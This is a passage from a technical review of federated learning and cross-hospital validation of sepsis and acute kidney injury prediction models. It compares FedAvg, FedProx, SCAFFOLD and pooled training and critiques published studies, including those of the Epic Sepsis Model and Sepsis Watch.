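where wᵗ is the set of shared parameters at the start of the round and μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-hospital example, with each hospital solving its new problem exactly, the shared w settles at 0.64 for μ = 1, 0.83 for μ = 9 and 0.89 for μ = 100. A stronger penalty brings it closer to 0.9 but slows training. Each round closes 70% of the remaining distance to the settling point when μ = 1, and less than 5% when μ = 100. Pathak and Wainwright proved that FedProx, too, generally misses the joint optimum.

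SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, estimates each hospital's drift and subtracts it from every local step:

w ← w − γ(gₖ(w) − cₖ + c)

Here gₖ(w) is the slope of hospital k's loss, cₖ is an estimate of that slope from earlier training, and c is the average of these estimates across hospitals. At the joint optimum of 0.9, the correct estimates are 0.9 for A and −0.9 for B, so their average is zero. A's corrected slope is then w − 0.9, and B's is 9(w − 1) + 0.9 = 9(w − 0.9). Both are zero at 0.9, so neither copy moves away from the optimum, however many local steps the hospitals take.

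The hospitals can start these estimates at zero, which makes the first round identical to FedAvg, and update them after each round from how far their copies of the model moved. Each hospital must store its estimate between rounds and send twice as many numbers as in FedAvg. When Karimireddy and colleagues increased a measure of the difference between two simulated participants from 1 to 100, FedAvg slowed down, while SCAFFOLD's speed did not change.

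SCAFFOLD's correction isn't quite perfect when hospitals train on random batches of patients, as they usually do. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) showed that it removes the error due to differences between participants but leaves a small error due to the random batches, and this error does not shrink as more participants join. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) reports a small advantage for SCAFFOLD over FedAvg in tests on hospital records and attributes most of it to the drift correction.

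Neither method solves conditional shift. At best, they produce the model that the hospitals would get by pooling their records, which in the drug example still gives every treated patient a 16% risk. Correcting drift can also make the model worse for one hospital. In the one-parameter example, moving w from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces B's loss from 1.125 to 0.045 but raises A's from 0.125 to 0.405. Li, Sahu and colleagues say that a single shared model would be ill-advised if the participants' distributions were entirely unrelated. Conditional shift calls for parameters that can vary by hospital, or for training that favours relationships that hold at every hospital.

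### A simulation with three sites

Simulations can show the effect of each type of shift separately, because researchers set the true relationships themselves. Li, Sahu and colleagues generated data with one setting that controlled how much the true models differed between participants and another that controlled how much the features differed. Training became less stable as the differences grew, but the researchers increased both settings together, so the results don't show which was responsible.

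Li, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare*, varied features and effects separately. They simulated three sites with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 patients, and repeated the main experiments with three times as many. Each patient had 20 features, of which six affected the outcome, with coefficients from −2 to 1 in a logistic model. The researchers then changed one aspect of the data at a time, lowering it at site 1 and raising it by the same percentage at site 3:

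- the features' averages, by 10% to 40%;
- the features' spread (standard deviation), by 10% to 40%, in runs that also had a 10% shift in averages;
- the features' effects on the outcome, by 10% or 20%.

With a 20% shift in effects, for example, the strongest coefficient was −1.6 at site 1, −2 at site 2 and −2.4 at site 3. The benchmark compared federated methods, including FedAvg and FedProx, with local and pooled models. It also included GLORE, a federated form of logistic regression that closely reproduces the pooled result.

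None of the shifts produced a significant difference in AUROC between the federated methods at any site. FedAvg's coefficients were about as accurate as GLORE's. FedProx's coefficients depended on the strength of its penalty, μ. When μ was 0.5 or 1, its coefficients for the two strongest features differed significantly from the pooled model's. This happened even when the three sites had identical distributions, so the shifts were not the cause. The penalty may have slowed training so much that it stopped too early.

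A narrower spread made it harder for a site to learn from its own data alone. In a version with 100 features, six of which mattered, the local model at site 1 found 84% of those six when there was no shift and 79% when the spread there was 40% smaller. The pooled model found about 99% in both cases. FedAvg found all six only because it kept all 100 features.

Shifts in effects mattered most for confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the true coefficients. GLORE's intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time in the simulations, but Li, Miao and colleagues warn that they may be unreliable for individual sites when effects differ. A single interval around −2 is unlikely to contain both −1.6 and −2.4, and more data would make this less likely by narrowing the interval.

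The lack of any difference in AUROC is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers multiplied all the effects at a site by the same factor, which leaves the order of patients' risks unchanged. A model with site 2's true coefficients would therefore rank patients at sites 1 and 3 just as well as those sites' own true models, but its predicted risks there would be wrong, an error that AUROC does not measure. With a 20% shift, a patient whose risk is 12% at site 2 would have a risk of 17% at site 1 and 8% at site 3.

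The benchmark was also simpler than real hospital data. The fitted models had the same logistic form as the model that generated the outcomes, and the simulated sites did not differ in how they recorded diagnoses or which tests they ordered. Every effect kept its sign at all three sites, so the simulation did not include a case like the drug that raises risk at one hospital and lowers it at another.

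## How models fare at hospitals they were not trained on

Differences between hospitals can make a model trained at one predict worse at another. Researchers test for this through external validation, in which they apply a finished model to a new hospital's patients, usually without changing it, and compare its AUROC there with its AUROC at the original hospital. None of the models in this section were trained with federated learning. For some, AUROC fell by as much as 0.2 at a new hospital, and for one it seems to have fallen by almost nothing.

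### Four intensive care databases

Rockenschaub and colleagues trained neural networks to predict, at every hour of a stay, whether AKI or sepsis would begin in the next six hours. They trained each network on one of four databases (AUMCdb, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV) and then tested it on the other three. Within the same database, the AUROC was 0.823 to 0.866 for AKI and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. It usually fell on the other databases. The largest drop, about 0.2, was for the AKI model trained on Amsterdam's AUMCdb and tested on eICU. Models from the two American databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV, transferred better, especially to each other.

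A model can keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still perform worse than a model trained there. The sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, which comes from Boston, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 there. Sepsis was easier to predict in the Boston data, so the eICU model's score rose even though it was 0.055 below the local model's. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend also training a local model at the new hospital, if it has enough patients, to show what AUROC was achievable.

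Pooled models, trained on three databases and tested on the fourth, did about as well as the best model from a single database. This is useful because nobody knows beforehand which database will suit a new hospital. For sepsis, the pooled models scored within 0.03 to 0.04 of a local model on eICU and MIMIC-IV. The results for AKI were less even. At the Swiss hospital, the pooled model scored 0.683, while a local model reached about 0.83. Pooled models also tended to overestimate risk, so a new hospital would often have to recalibrate them.

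The researchers then tried five training methods designed to make models generalise. All five push the model towards relationships that hold in more than one source, which is close in spirit to what Pan and colleagues attempt. VREx, for example, penalises a model whose loss differs between training sources, and GroupDRO gives the most weight to the source with the highest loss. These are their AUROCs for AKI, with the tested database left out of training each time:

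| Tested on | Ordinary pooled training | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 0.856 | 0.802 | 0.856 |
| HiRID | 0.683 | 0.754 | 0.686 |
| eICU | 0.804 | 0.656 | 0.815 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.833 |

The largest improvement over ordinary training came from VREx at the Swiss hospital, but VREx did considerably worse than ordinary training everywhere else. GroupDRO was never significantly worse than ordinary training, but it was significantly better in only 2 of 12 comparisons, even at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Those 12 comparisons include a third task, predicting death. For sepsis, no method was significantly better than ordinary training on any database.

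Three training sources may be too few, because a relationship can hold in all three by chance. More sources would make that less likely, but they also help ordinary training. Earlier studies that divided eICU by US region found that ordinary models already transferred well between regions, which left little room for a special method to improve on them. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that, with 208 hospitals in the database, almost every test hospital resembles at least one training hospital. Most federated experiments also take their hospitals from eICU, so the differences between those hospitals may be milder than the differences between hospitals in separate countries.

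### An AKI model at six health systems

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, examined why a model does worse at other hospitals. They trained a model on about 88,000 of the 153,821 hospital stays they had from the University of Kansas Medical Center and kept the rest for calibration and testing. They then tested it at five other health systems in the central United States. The model used boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, to predict AKI within the next 48 hours. The patients came from all wards, not only intensive care, and all six systems already stored their data in a common format.

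The model's AUROC for moderate to severe AKI, in which creatinine typically at least doubles, was 0.81 on later patients in Kansas. At the other five systems it ranged from 0.68 to 0.80, a drop of 0.01 to 0.13.

Song and colleagues also refitted the model on each system's own patients. When predicting any AKI within 24 hours, the imported model scored between 0.66 and 0.81 across the five systems, and the refitted models scored between 0.83 and 0.89. In one 48-hour example at site 5, the imported model scored 0.71 and the refitted model 0.83, but the imported model's calibration was not significantly worse.

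Some of the loss came from differences in record-keeping. The second most important feature in the Kansas model was a code for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. The other five systems did not use that code because they recorded the drug at a different level of detail in RxNorm, a standard list of drug names. Their patients presumably received vancomycin too, but the model treated them all as if they had not. Although the six systems shared a data format, only 1,933 of the 38,920 variables in the Kansas data existed at all six.

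Other features, including several glucose tests, were important at only one or two systems, again partly because laboratories coded them differently. Creatinine, age, height, body mass index, haemoglobin and a clotting test were important everywhere. This partly agrees with Rajendran and colleagues' finding in eICU that medications were the features most specific to a hospital, but here many laboratory tests were specific too.

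Even a shared feature could have different effects at different systems. In models that left out creatinine and urea, higher haemoglobin was associated with a higher risk of AKI at one system and a lower risk at another, and had no clear effect at the remaining four. (The paper's results and discussion are inconsistent about which system showed the higher risk and which the lower.) This looks like conditional shift with a change of sign, but the evidence is only suggestive because a feature's effect in a fitted model depends on which other features the model contains.

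Song and colleagues propose using the distance between two hospitals' feature distributions to predict how far a model's AUROC will drop before moving it from one to the other. With the 13 most important features, the correlation between distance and drop was 0.95, and AUROC fell by about a further 0.034 for each additional 0.1 of distance. That correlation is probably inflated, since it rests on five target systems and the researchers chose 13 features because that number worked best. However, they also found correlations above 0.9 for 16 of 18 other models. The distance doesn't use outcomes, so it would miss conditional shift between hospitals with similar patients.

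### How the scoring method changes the result

A loss in AUROC also depends on which predictions the researchers count. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* tests this directly. Its authors took sepsis models that Rockenschaub's team had trained on MIMIC-IV and applied them, unchanged, to 40,132 stays in eight Berlin intensive care units. They scored the same predictions in three ways:

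- **Continuous:** every hourly prediction counts, and the correct answer is "yes" if sepsis begins within six hours.
- **Fixed horizon:** one prediction per patient counts, made six hours before sepsis begins.
- **Peak score:** only the patient's highest prediction counts.

With continuous scoring, the AUROC was 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin. The fixed horizon gave 0.61 in Berlin, and the peak score gave about the same as continuous scoring.

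A second choice is where to stop the records of patients who never become septic. Researchers can follow them until they leave (or, in this study, for at most seven days), or draw stopping times from the septic patients, as Pan and colleagues do, which the Berlin researchers call onset matching. Onset matching lowered the continuous AUROC by 0.06 in Boston and hardly changed it in Berlin, so the apparent loss from moving the model shrank from 0.17 to 0.11, even though the model and patients were the same. With a fixed horizon, matching lowered the Boston AUROC by 0.14.

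Patients are usually stable in the hours before they go home, so a model can easily give them a low risk then, which raises its AUROC. Matching removes many of these hours.

Peak scores have the opposite problem. The longer a model monitors a patient, the more likely it is to produce a high score by chance, and patients without sepsis tend to have longer records than septic patients do before onset. Matching the stopping times raised the peak-score AUROC in Berlin by 0.08, to about 0.75. The AUROC for the same model and patients in Berlin could therefore range from 0.61 to 0.75, depending on the evaluation method.

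The researchers prefer continuous scoring without matching, because a model on a real ward runs continuously and nobody knows in advance when sepsis will start. Scored this way, the model performed considerably worse when moved to Berlin. At a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases, patients without sepsis set off an alarm about once every four hours in Boston and about once every two hours in Berlin.

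### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals already use models that they did not train. The best-known is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic fitted the model, a logistic regression, to pooled data from three health care organisations. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the stay.

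Epic's own documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. A 2021 test at the University of Michigan, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of 2,552 septic patients. About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

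Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and timed the onset differently, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to a failure to transfer. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but calls a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise.

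Timing alone can produce a gap this large. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same model on 77,582 stays at Michigan with three different cut-offs:

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

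The signs were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model uses antibiotics as a feature, so a high score may only reflect a doctor's decision to treat. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying the model is meant to find patients whom staff might otherwise miss. By that standard, the model's result of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance.

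The AUROC may understate the model's performance a little. Both Michigan studies used each stay's highest score, a method that lowers the AUROC when patients without sepsis have longer records. In Kamran's study, half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while half of the others stayed for more than 86 hours. This difference would bias the AUROC downward, though the study does not show by how much.

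The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals that used it under similar conditions. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions. The comparison can't show which trait matters most, because it covers only nine hospitals and the traits tend to occur together at large referral centres.

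*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 from external tests of this one model. The lowest matches Kamran's result, which would have been 0.87 at the same hospital with a different cut-off.

### The newer version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is trained to predict Sepsis-3, so its training label is close to the one researchers now use to test it.

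Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the model after it went live at four health systems, over 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. All four had tuned it locally beforehand.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
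| AUROC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, every prediction counted | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who became septic | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version, which ran silently alongside the new one at the same four systems, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, lower than the new version at each system. Local tuning may explain some of the improvement. But Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its design, and nobody tested the new version without tuning, so the study does not show how much the tuning contributed.

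Even though each system's model was adjusted to its own patients, the AUROCs still differed by up to 0.10. Wong and colleagues point to the kind of sepsis each system treats. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, where more cases begin after admission, in patients already ill with something else. Emory's data include community hospitals, and MetroHealth is a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. More of the septic patients at Emory and MetroHealth arrive with an infection caught outside the hospital, which is easier to recognise.

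Workflow also affects which patients the model can assess reliably. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. This removed 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

The scoring method even changes which system looks better. Emory is ahead of Oregon by 0.05 when each visit gets one result, but behind by 0.03 when every prediction during the hospital stay is counted.

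Score thresholds don't carry over between hospitals either. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would miss well over 40% of its septic patients.

The model's alerts could have inflated its measured performance. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 label, so the alert itself can make a patient more likely to be labelled as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

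### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch is the best example of a model that kept its accuracy at new hospitals. Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina built this neural network from hospital encounters in 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it without local tuning to 205,005 emergency department visits at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The visits took place in 2020 and 2021, a period that included the start of the pandemic. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the sites.

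The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* gives several AUROCs for the model at Duke: 0.882 on patients held out from the original data, 0.943 on later patients, and 0.83 in the discussion. Whether the model did worse in Ohio depends on which figure is used. Its AUROC was slightly below 0.943 at three of the Ohio sites and above it at the fourth, but it was above 0.83 at all four. No one trained a local model in Ohio, so it is also unclear how much better a model could have done there.

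The setting probably explains much of the success. Most emergency department patients are not critically ill, so a patient about to become septic stands out far more than in an intensive care unit. The study covers only the first 36 hours of each visit, which favours infections that patients already had on arrival. The sepsis rate was also low, at 3.4%, and the nine-hospital comparison linked low rates to better performance of the Epic model.

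Predictors of sepsis can differ even between departments of one hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 38% in intensive care. Different patient numbers could explain some of that gap. Only lactate was consistently associated with sepsis across all nine departments.

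The label also helped, because the Ohio test defined sepsis in essentially the same way as the model's training. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, which describes the original model, defines sepsis as at least two signs of inflammation (such as a fast heart rate or fever), an order for a blood culture, and at least one sign of organ failure. Much of this definition is based on vital signs and laboratory results, which the model also receives as inputs. A patient who already has a fast heart rate, a fever and low blood pressure needs only a culture order to count as septic.

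Most alerts were wrong even at the site with the highest AUROC. The Green site, a standalone emergency department, had an AUROC of 0.960, the highest of the four, but at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 16% of its alerts were correct, compared with 24% at the main hospital in Akron, where the AUROC was 0.919.

### Telling the causes apart

A model may do worse at a new hospital because of drift, overfitting or a different label, and an external test alone measures only their combined effect. Testing on held-out patients at the original hospital reveals ordinary overfitting, where the model has learned chance patterns in its training patients. Rockenschaub's and Song's figures for the original hospital come from held-out patients, so this kind of overfitting should not account for much of the drops in performance they report.

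Evaluating a model on held-out patients from its training hospital can't show whether it depends on how that hospital orders tests, because the same habits shaped those patients' records. If a model relies on a Boston hospital's habits, one can say that it is overfitted to Boston or that the link between test and outcome differs between Boston and Berlin, and both descriptions fit the same facts.

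The Berlin study shows some signs of this. When the models predicted sepsis up to 100 hours ahead, the AUROC fell towards chance in Berlin but stayed higher in Boston, possibly because the models had picked up local patterns or general frailty. In one comparison, a plain logistic regression outperformed the neural network in Berlin, although the neural network had done better in Boston.

Comparing an imported model with a locally trained one measures how much accuracy is lost by importing, after allowing for how hard the local patients are to predict. But the local model also learns local labeling practices. If staff on one unit document sepsis carefully and staff on another seldom do, a local model can raise its AUROC by learning which unit a patient is in. The imported model will then have a lower AUROC by comparison, even if it identifies the patients who are really septic equally well.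 The same problem affects comparisons with Song's refitted models, which could learn from each system's own drug codes.

Label differences also affect the Berlin result. The Boston labels required both a culture and antibiotics, but the Berlin labels required only antibiotics, so some of the drop from 0.84 to 0.67 may reflect a change in what counts as sepsis. To find out how much, doctors would have to review the same patients' charts at both hospitals. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity* uses a cohort in which a team of specialists confirmed every case of sepsis as it happened, but the cohort comes from a single hospital.

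## Experiments with federated training

A model that loses accuracy at a new hospital might recover some of it if that hospital takes part in the training. Experiments on federated training test this by comparing a federated model with local models, a pooled model or both. The comparison with local models shows whether hospitals benefit from one another's data, and the comparison with a pooled model shows how much accuracy they lose by keeping their records separate. In most of the experiments on sepsis and AKI, the participants are only partitions of one database.

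### Local, pooled and federated models at seven hospitals

Rajendran and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on 354 features from their seven eICU hospitals, using logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. Each range below gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the hospitals.

| Model and task | Local | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, AKI from 24 hours of data | 0.680–0.809 | 0.672–0.742 | 0.742–0.834 |
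| Logistic regression, AKI from 48 hours of data | 0.680–0.809 | 0.683–0.744 | 0.722–0.835 |
| Logistic regression, sepsis | 0.771–0.834 | 0.731–0.800 | 0.833–0.862 |
| Neural network, AKI from 24 hours of data | 0.677–0.821 | 0.78–0.827 | 0.732–0.839 |
| Neural network, AKI from 48 hours of data | 0.673–0.800 | 0.686–0.755 | 0.720–0.833 |
| Neural network, sepsis | 0.772–0.829 | 0.732–0.793 | 0.823–0.861 |

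Two entries look like misprints. The local logistic regressions have identical ranges for both AKI tasks, and the pooled network's range for the 24-hour task doesn't fit the paper's summary, where the pooled models rank below the local ones.

It makes sense that the federated models beat the local ones. The largest hospital had 5,919 patients in the sepsis cohort, but only 89 were septic, which is very few for a model with 354 features. Training on other hospitals' patients as well should help a lot.

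Much more surprisingly, the federated models beat the pooled ones. For sepsis, the federated logistic regression scored higher at its worst hospital (0.833) than the pooled one did at its best (0.800). In theory, federated averaging should at best match pooling, since both use the same patients' data.

### Why did pooling do so badly?

Rajendran and colleagues suggest that differences between the hospitals made the pooled model perform worse. That could explain why it did worse than the local models, but the federated model was trained on data with the same differences. The researchers also observe that the federated models' weights were closer to zero. Smaller weights make a model simpler, and simpler models often do better on new patients. This may well be right, but it doesn't explain why federated training produced smaller weights.

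The training schedule may be the reason. All the models made 200 passes through their data and updated their weights after every 64 patients. With four-fifths of the AKI patients in each training set, the pooled model made about 272 updates per pass, or 54,000 in total, while an average hospital's model made about 39 per pass, or 7,800 in total. In each of the 200 rounds, the federated model averaged seven copies that had each made about 39 updates, so its weights also changed by only about 7,800 updates' worth. The running times fit this calculation, since the pooled logistic regression took 19 seconds to train and the average local one took 2.5 seconds.

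So the pooled model had about seven times as many updates to build up large weights and fit chance patterns. Stopping training earlier might have helped. This explanation isn't certain either, because the pooled model also had seven times as many patients as an average local model, which should have protected it against overfitting. The code and processed data are public, so researchers could check by stopping the pooled model's training when its score on held-out patients peaks.

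Federated and pooled training also weighted rare outcomes differently. The researchers gave extra weight to patients who developed the condition, and in federated training each hospital set these weights from its own data, which evens out differences in prevalence between hospitals. A pooled model with one set of weights could instead learn that a drug used mainly at a high-sepsis hospital signals sepsis, which would not help it rank patients within that hospital. But the federated advantage was about as large for AKI, whose rates differ much less between hospitals, so the weighting is unlikely to be the main cause.

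The paper's text and formula give different averaging rules, but the choice of rule probably doesn't explain the gap either. The largest hospital has 25% of the AKI patients and would get 14% of the weight if all hospitals were weighted equally. That difference could change the results at individual hospitals, but it seems too small to raise AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10 across the whole range.

### Which features the shared models rely on

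Rajendran and colleagues also asked whether shared models neglect features that matter at only a few hospitals. They ranked the features in each model by how much they moved its predictions, and then calculated a "unique importance score" for each feature:

score = exp(−r/100) × (1 − s)

Here r is the feature's rank, with 1 the most important, and s is the share of hospitals whose local models rank it in their top 100. For the local models, the researchers averaged the exponential term across hospitals. A high score means that a feature is important at only a few hospitals. A drug that ranks 10th at one hospital and outside the top 100 at the other six scores 0.905 × 6/7 = 0.78, while a creatinine measurement that ranks first at all seven scores zero.

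The scores from the local models correlated strongly with those from the pooled and federated models (0.84 to 0.93). The researchers concluded that shared models give more weight to features that are important at most hospitals and disregard those important at only a few.

The correlation is weak evidence for this because both scores contain the same factor, 1 − s. A feature in every hospital's top 100 therefore scores zero on both, whatever its rank in the shared model. Even if a feature's rank in the shared model were unrelated to its rank in the local models, the two scores would have a correlation of about 0.79, assuming both ranks were spread evenly from 1 to 100 and s evenly from one hospital to all seven. Most of the reported correlation could therefore come from the formula.

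The researchers' plots show fewer hospital-specific features for the shared models. But each shared plot uses one top-100 list, while the local plots combine seven, which will bring in more features that appear on only one list. A better test would compare a feature's rank in the shared model with the proportion of hospitals where it matters.

The conclusion may still be correct, because averaging tends to shrink a weight that is large at one hospital and near zero at the others. Rajendran and colleagues warn that a shared model could fail to capture local characteristics that help prediction.

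The last creatinine value and the use of sodium chloride solution were important features at most hospitals, but plots of individual features show that their relationship to predicted risk varied between hospitals. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because each local model had few positive patients.

### A more controlled test at 49 hospitals

Tertulino and colleagues compared federated and pooled training more carefully, though they predicted death in hospital rather than sepsis or AKI. Their main test used 99,987 hospital stays at 49 eICU hospitals, each with at least 100 deaths. The features covered demographics, how the patient arrived, the type of intensive care unit and 11 laboratory tests from the first day. They ran a second test on 12 care units of one Boston hospital. They simulated both federations on a single computer.

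They repeated each main comparison ten times with different divisions of the patients. For every method, they chose the settings and the stopping point on validation patients, who were separate from both the training and test patients. The pooled model stopped once its validation loss had not improved for five passes. These are the average AUROCs:

| Training method | 49 eICU hospitals | 12 Boston care units |
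|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.813 | 0.874 |
| FedProx | 0.815 | 0.877 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.819 | 0.886 |
| Pooled | 0.818 | 0.888 |

With this stopping rule, federated training had no real advantage over pooling. SCAFFOLD, which corrects client drift, matched the pooled model across the 49 hospitals, and FedAvg was 0.005 behind. This makes it more likely that the pooled models in Rajendran's study did badly because of how they were trained.

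SCAFFOLD had a small but consistent advantage over FedAvg, and ranked first among seven federated methods in all ten repetitions of both tests. Since SCAFFOLD also used a different local training procedure, the researchers gave FedAvg the same procedure as a control. That raised FedAvg to 0.816 on eICU, so a little over half of SCAFFOLD's advantage came from its drift correction. When the researchers combined the other 158 hospitals into a single extra participant in one variant, FedProx scored 0.819 and SCAFFOLD 0.815.

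In a simple form of personalisation, each hospital trained the finished shared model for one more pass on its own patients. This added at most 0.002 to AUROC at the 49 hospitals. In the Boston federation it added 0.010 to 0.024 for six of the methods, but only 0.003 for SCAFFOLD. The emergency department there had 79% of the stays, so a shared model was more likely to fit some units poorly. Local training corrected much of this, and afterwards the AUROCs of the seven methods were within 0.006 of one another.

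The study includes no local models trained from scratch, so it shows how close federated training comes to training on pooled data, but not how much each hospital gains by joining.

### Protocol and calibration

Some routine choices had larger effects than the choice of federated method. The best and worst of the seven methods differed by only 0.009 on eICU and 0.019 in Boston. By comparison:

- Using the model from the last of 50 rounds, instead of the best round, lowered FedAvg's AUROC by 0.084 in Boston. On eICU it made almost no difference.
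- Creating artificial deaths within each participant's data, a common remedy for rare outcomes, lowered AUROC by an average of 0.051 in Boston and 0.019 on eICU.
- Adding counts of diagnosis and procedure codes raised AUROC by 0.038 in a separate pooled model. Staff assign those codes at discharge, so a real model could not have used them.
- Tuning SCAFFOLD raised its AUROC by 0.023 on eICU, in the one division of patients where the researchers checked this. With default settings it would probably have done worse than FedAvg.

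The 0.084 loss in Boston is about as large as the gap between Rajendran's federated and pooled models. FedAvg peaked there after about seven rounds and then got worse, so a study with a fixed number of rounds would have reported much weaker performance.

The researchers also measured calibration, which most federated studies leave out. In the main tests, each participant gave extra weight to its deaths, usually in proportion to how rare they were. At a hospital where 10% of patients die, each death counts as much as nine survivals, which multiplies the predicted odds by about nine. A patient with a true risk of 10% then gets a prediction of about 50%. On eICU, predicted risks differed from observed death rates by 0.27 on average.

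Platt scaling corrected most of this. It fits a two-parameter logistic regression that converts the model's predictions into better-calibrated risks. The average error fell to 0.006, and AUROC stayed the same. Training without extra weights gave similar AUROCs, and its Brier scores (a measure of error in predicted risks) were about as good as those after Platt scaling. The weights therefore seem to have helped little.

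Tertulino and colleagues fitted one calibration correction for all 49 hospitals and checked it on all the test patients together. Death rates ranged from 5.3% to 17.5% between hospitals, so predictions could still be too high at one hospital and too low at another. The problem could be worse for sepsis. If the hospitals in Rajendran and colleagues' study set their training weights in the usual way, each septic patient counted about 65 times at the hospital with the lowest sepsis rate and four times at the one with the highest. Each hospital would probably need its own correction. Rajendran and colleagues did not report calibration.

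### How far do the mortality results carry over?

The findings about training probably apply to sepsis and AKI too, because client drift, a badly chosen stopping point and extra weight on rare cases can affect a model whatever it predicts. It is also plausible that federated and pooled training would perform about equally well for other outcomes, although the size of any gap will depend on the data.

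The small benefit from personalisation is a weaker guide to sepsis prediction. Tertulino's models predicted deaths, which hospitals record much more consistently than sepsis, so there was less reason for the models to differ between hospitals. The features also included no medications, which varied most between hospitals in Rajendran's data. Personalisation could be more useful when a drug is associated with different risks at different hospitals. The method tested was also fairly weak, since it added only one extra pass of training.

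A larger gain from personalisation for sepsis would not always be good news, because some of it could come from learning local labelling habits.

### Experiments on AKI

Dang, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, used eICU data to simulate a federation of 20 hospitals for predicting death and one of 28 hospitals, with 6,641 patients, for predicting AKI. The AKI model used seven hours of data to predict whether a patient would develop AKI, defined only by low urine output, in the next hour. Its 22 features included whether the patient was on a ventilator or receiving sedatives or drugs to raise blood pressure.

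| AKI model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.709 | 0.697–0.722 |
| FedProx | 0.691 | 0.679–0.703 |
| FedAvg | 0.724 | 0.712–0.736 |
| FedYogi | 0.732 | 0.720–0.743 |
| Pooled | 0.735 | 0.724–0.747 |

FedYogi, which changes how the server applies the averaged update, came within 0.003 of the pooled model's micro AUROC. FedAvg's gain over the local models was only 0.015, for hospitals with an average of 237 patients each. Even this may overstate the benefit, because differences in scale between the 28 local models could have lowered their micro AUROC.

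FedProx did worse than the local models. Dang and colleagues suggest that the eICU hospitals were too similar to benefit from it, but similarity would explain a lack of improvement better than it would explain worse performance. The short training may have mattered more, because there were only four rounds and FedProx's penalty slows each hospital's progress within a round. Dang and colleagues do not report how strong the penalty was. The comparison also favoured the pooled model, since they used validation patients to choose its best version but took the federated models from the last round.

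The clearest example of a real federation comes from Taiwan. In *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury in critically ill patients*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) connected five hospitals through a shared platform. The lead hospital, in Taichung, sent the others a software package to clean their data and define the features in the same way. Training took 30 rounds, with two local passes in each.

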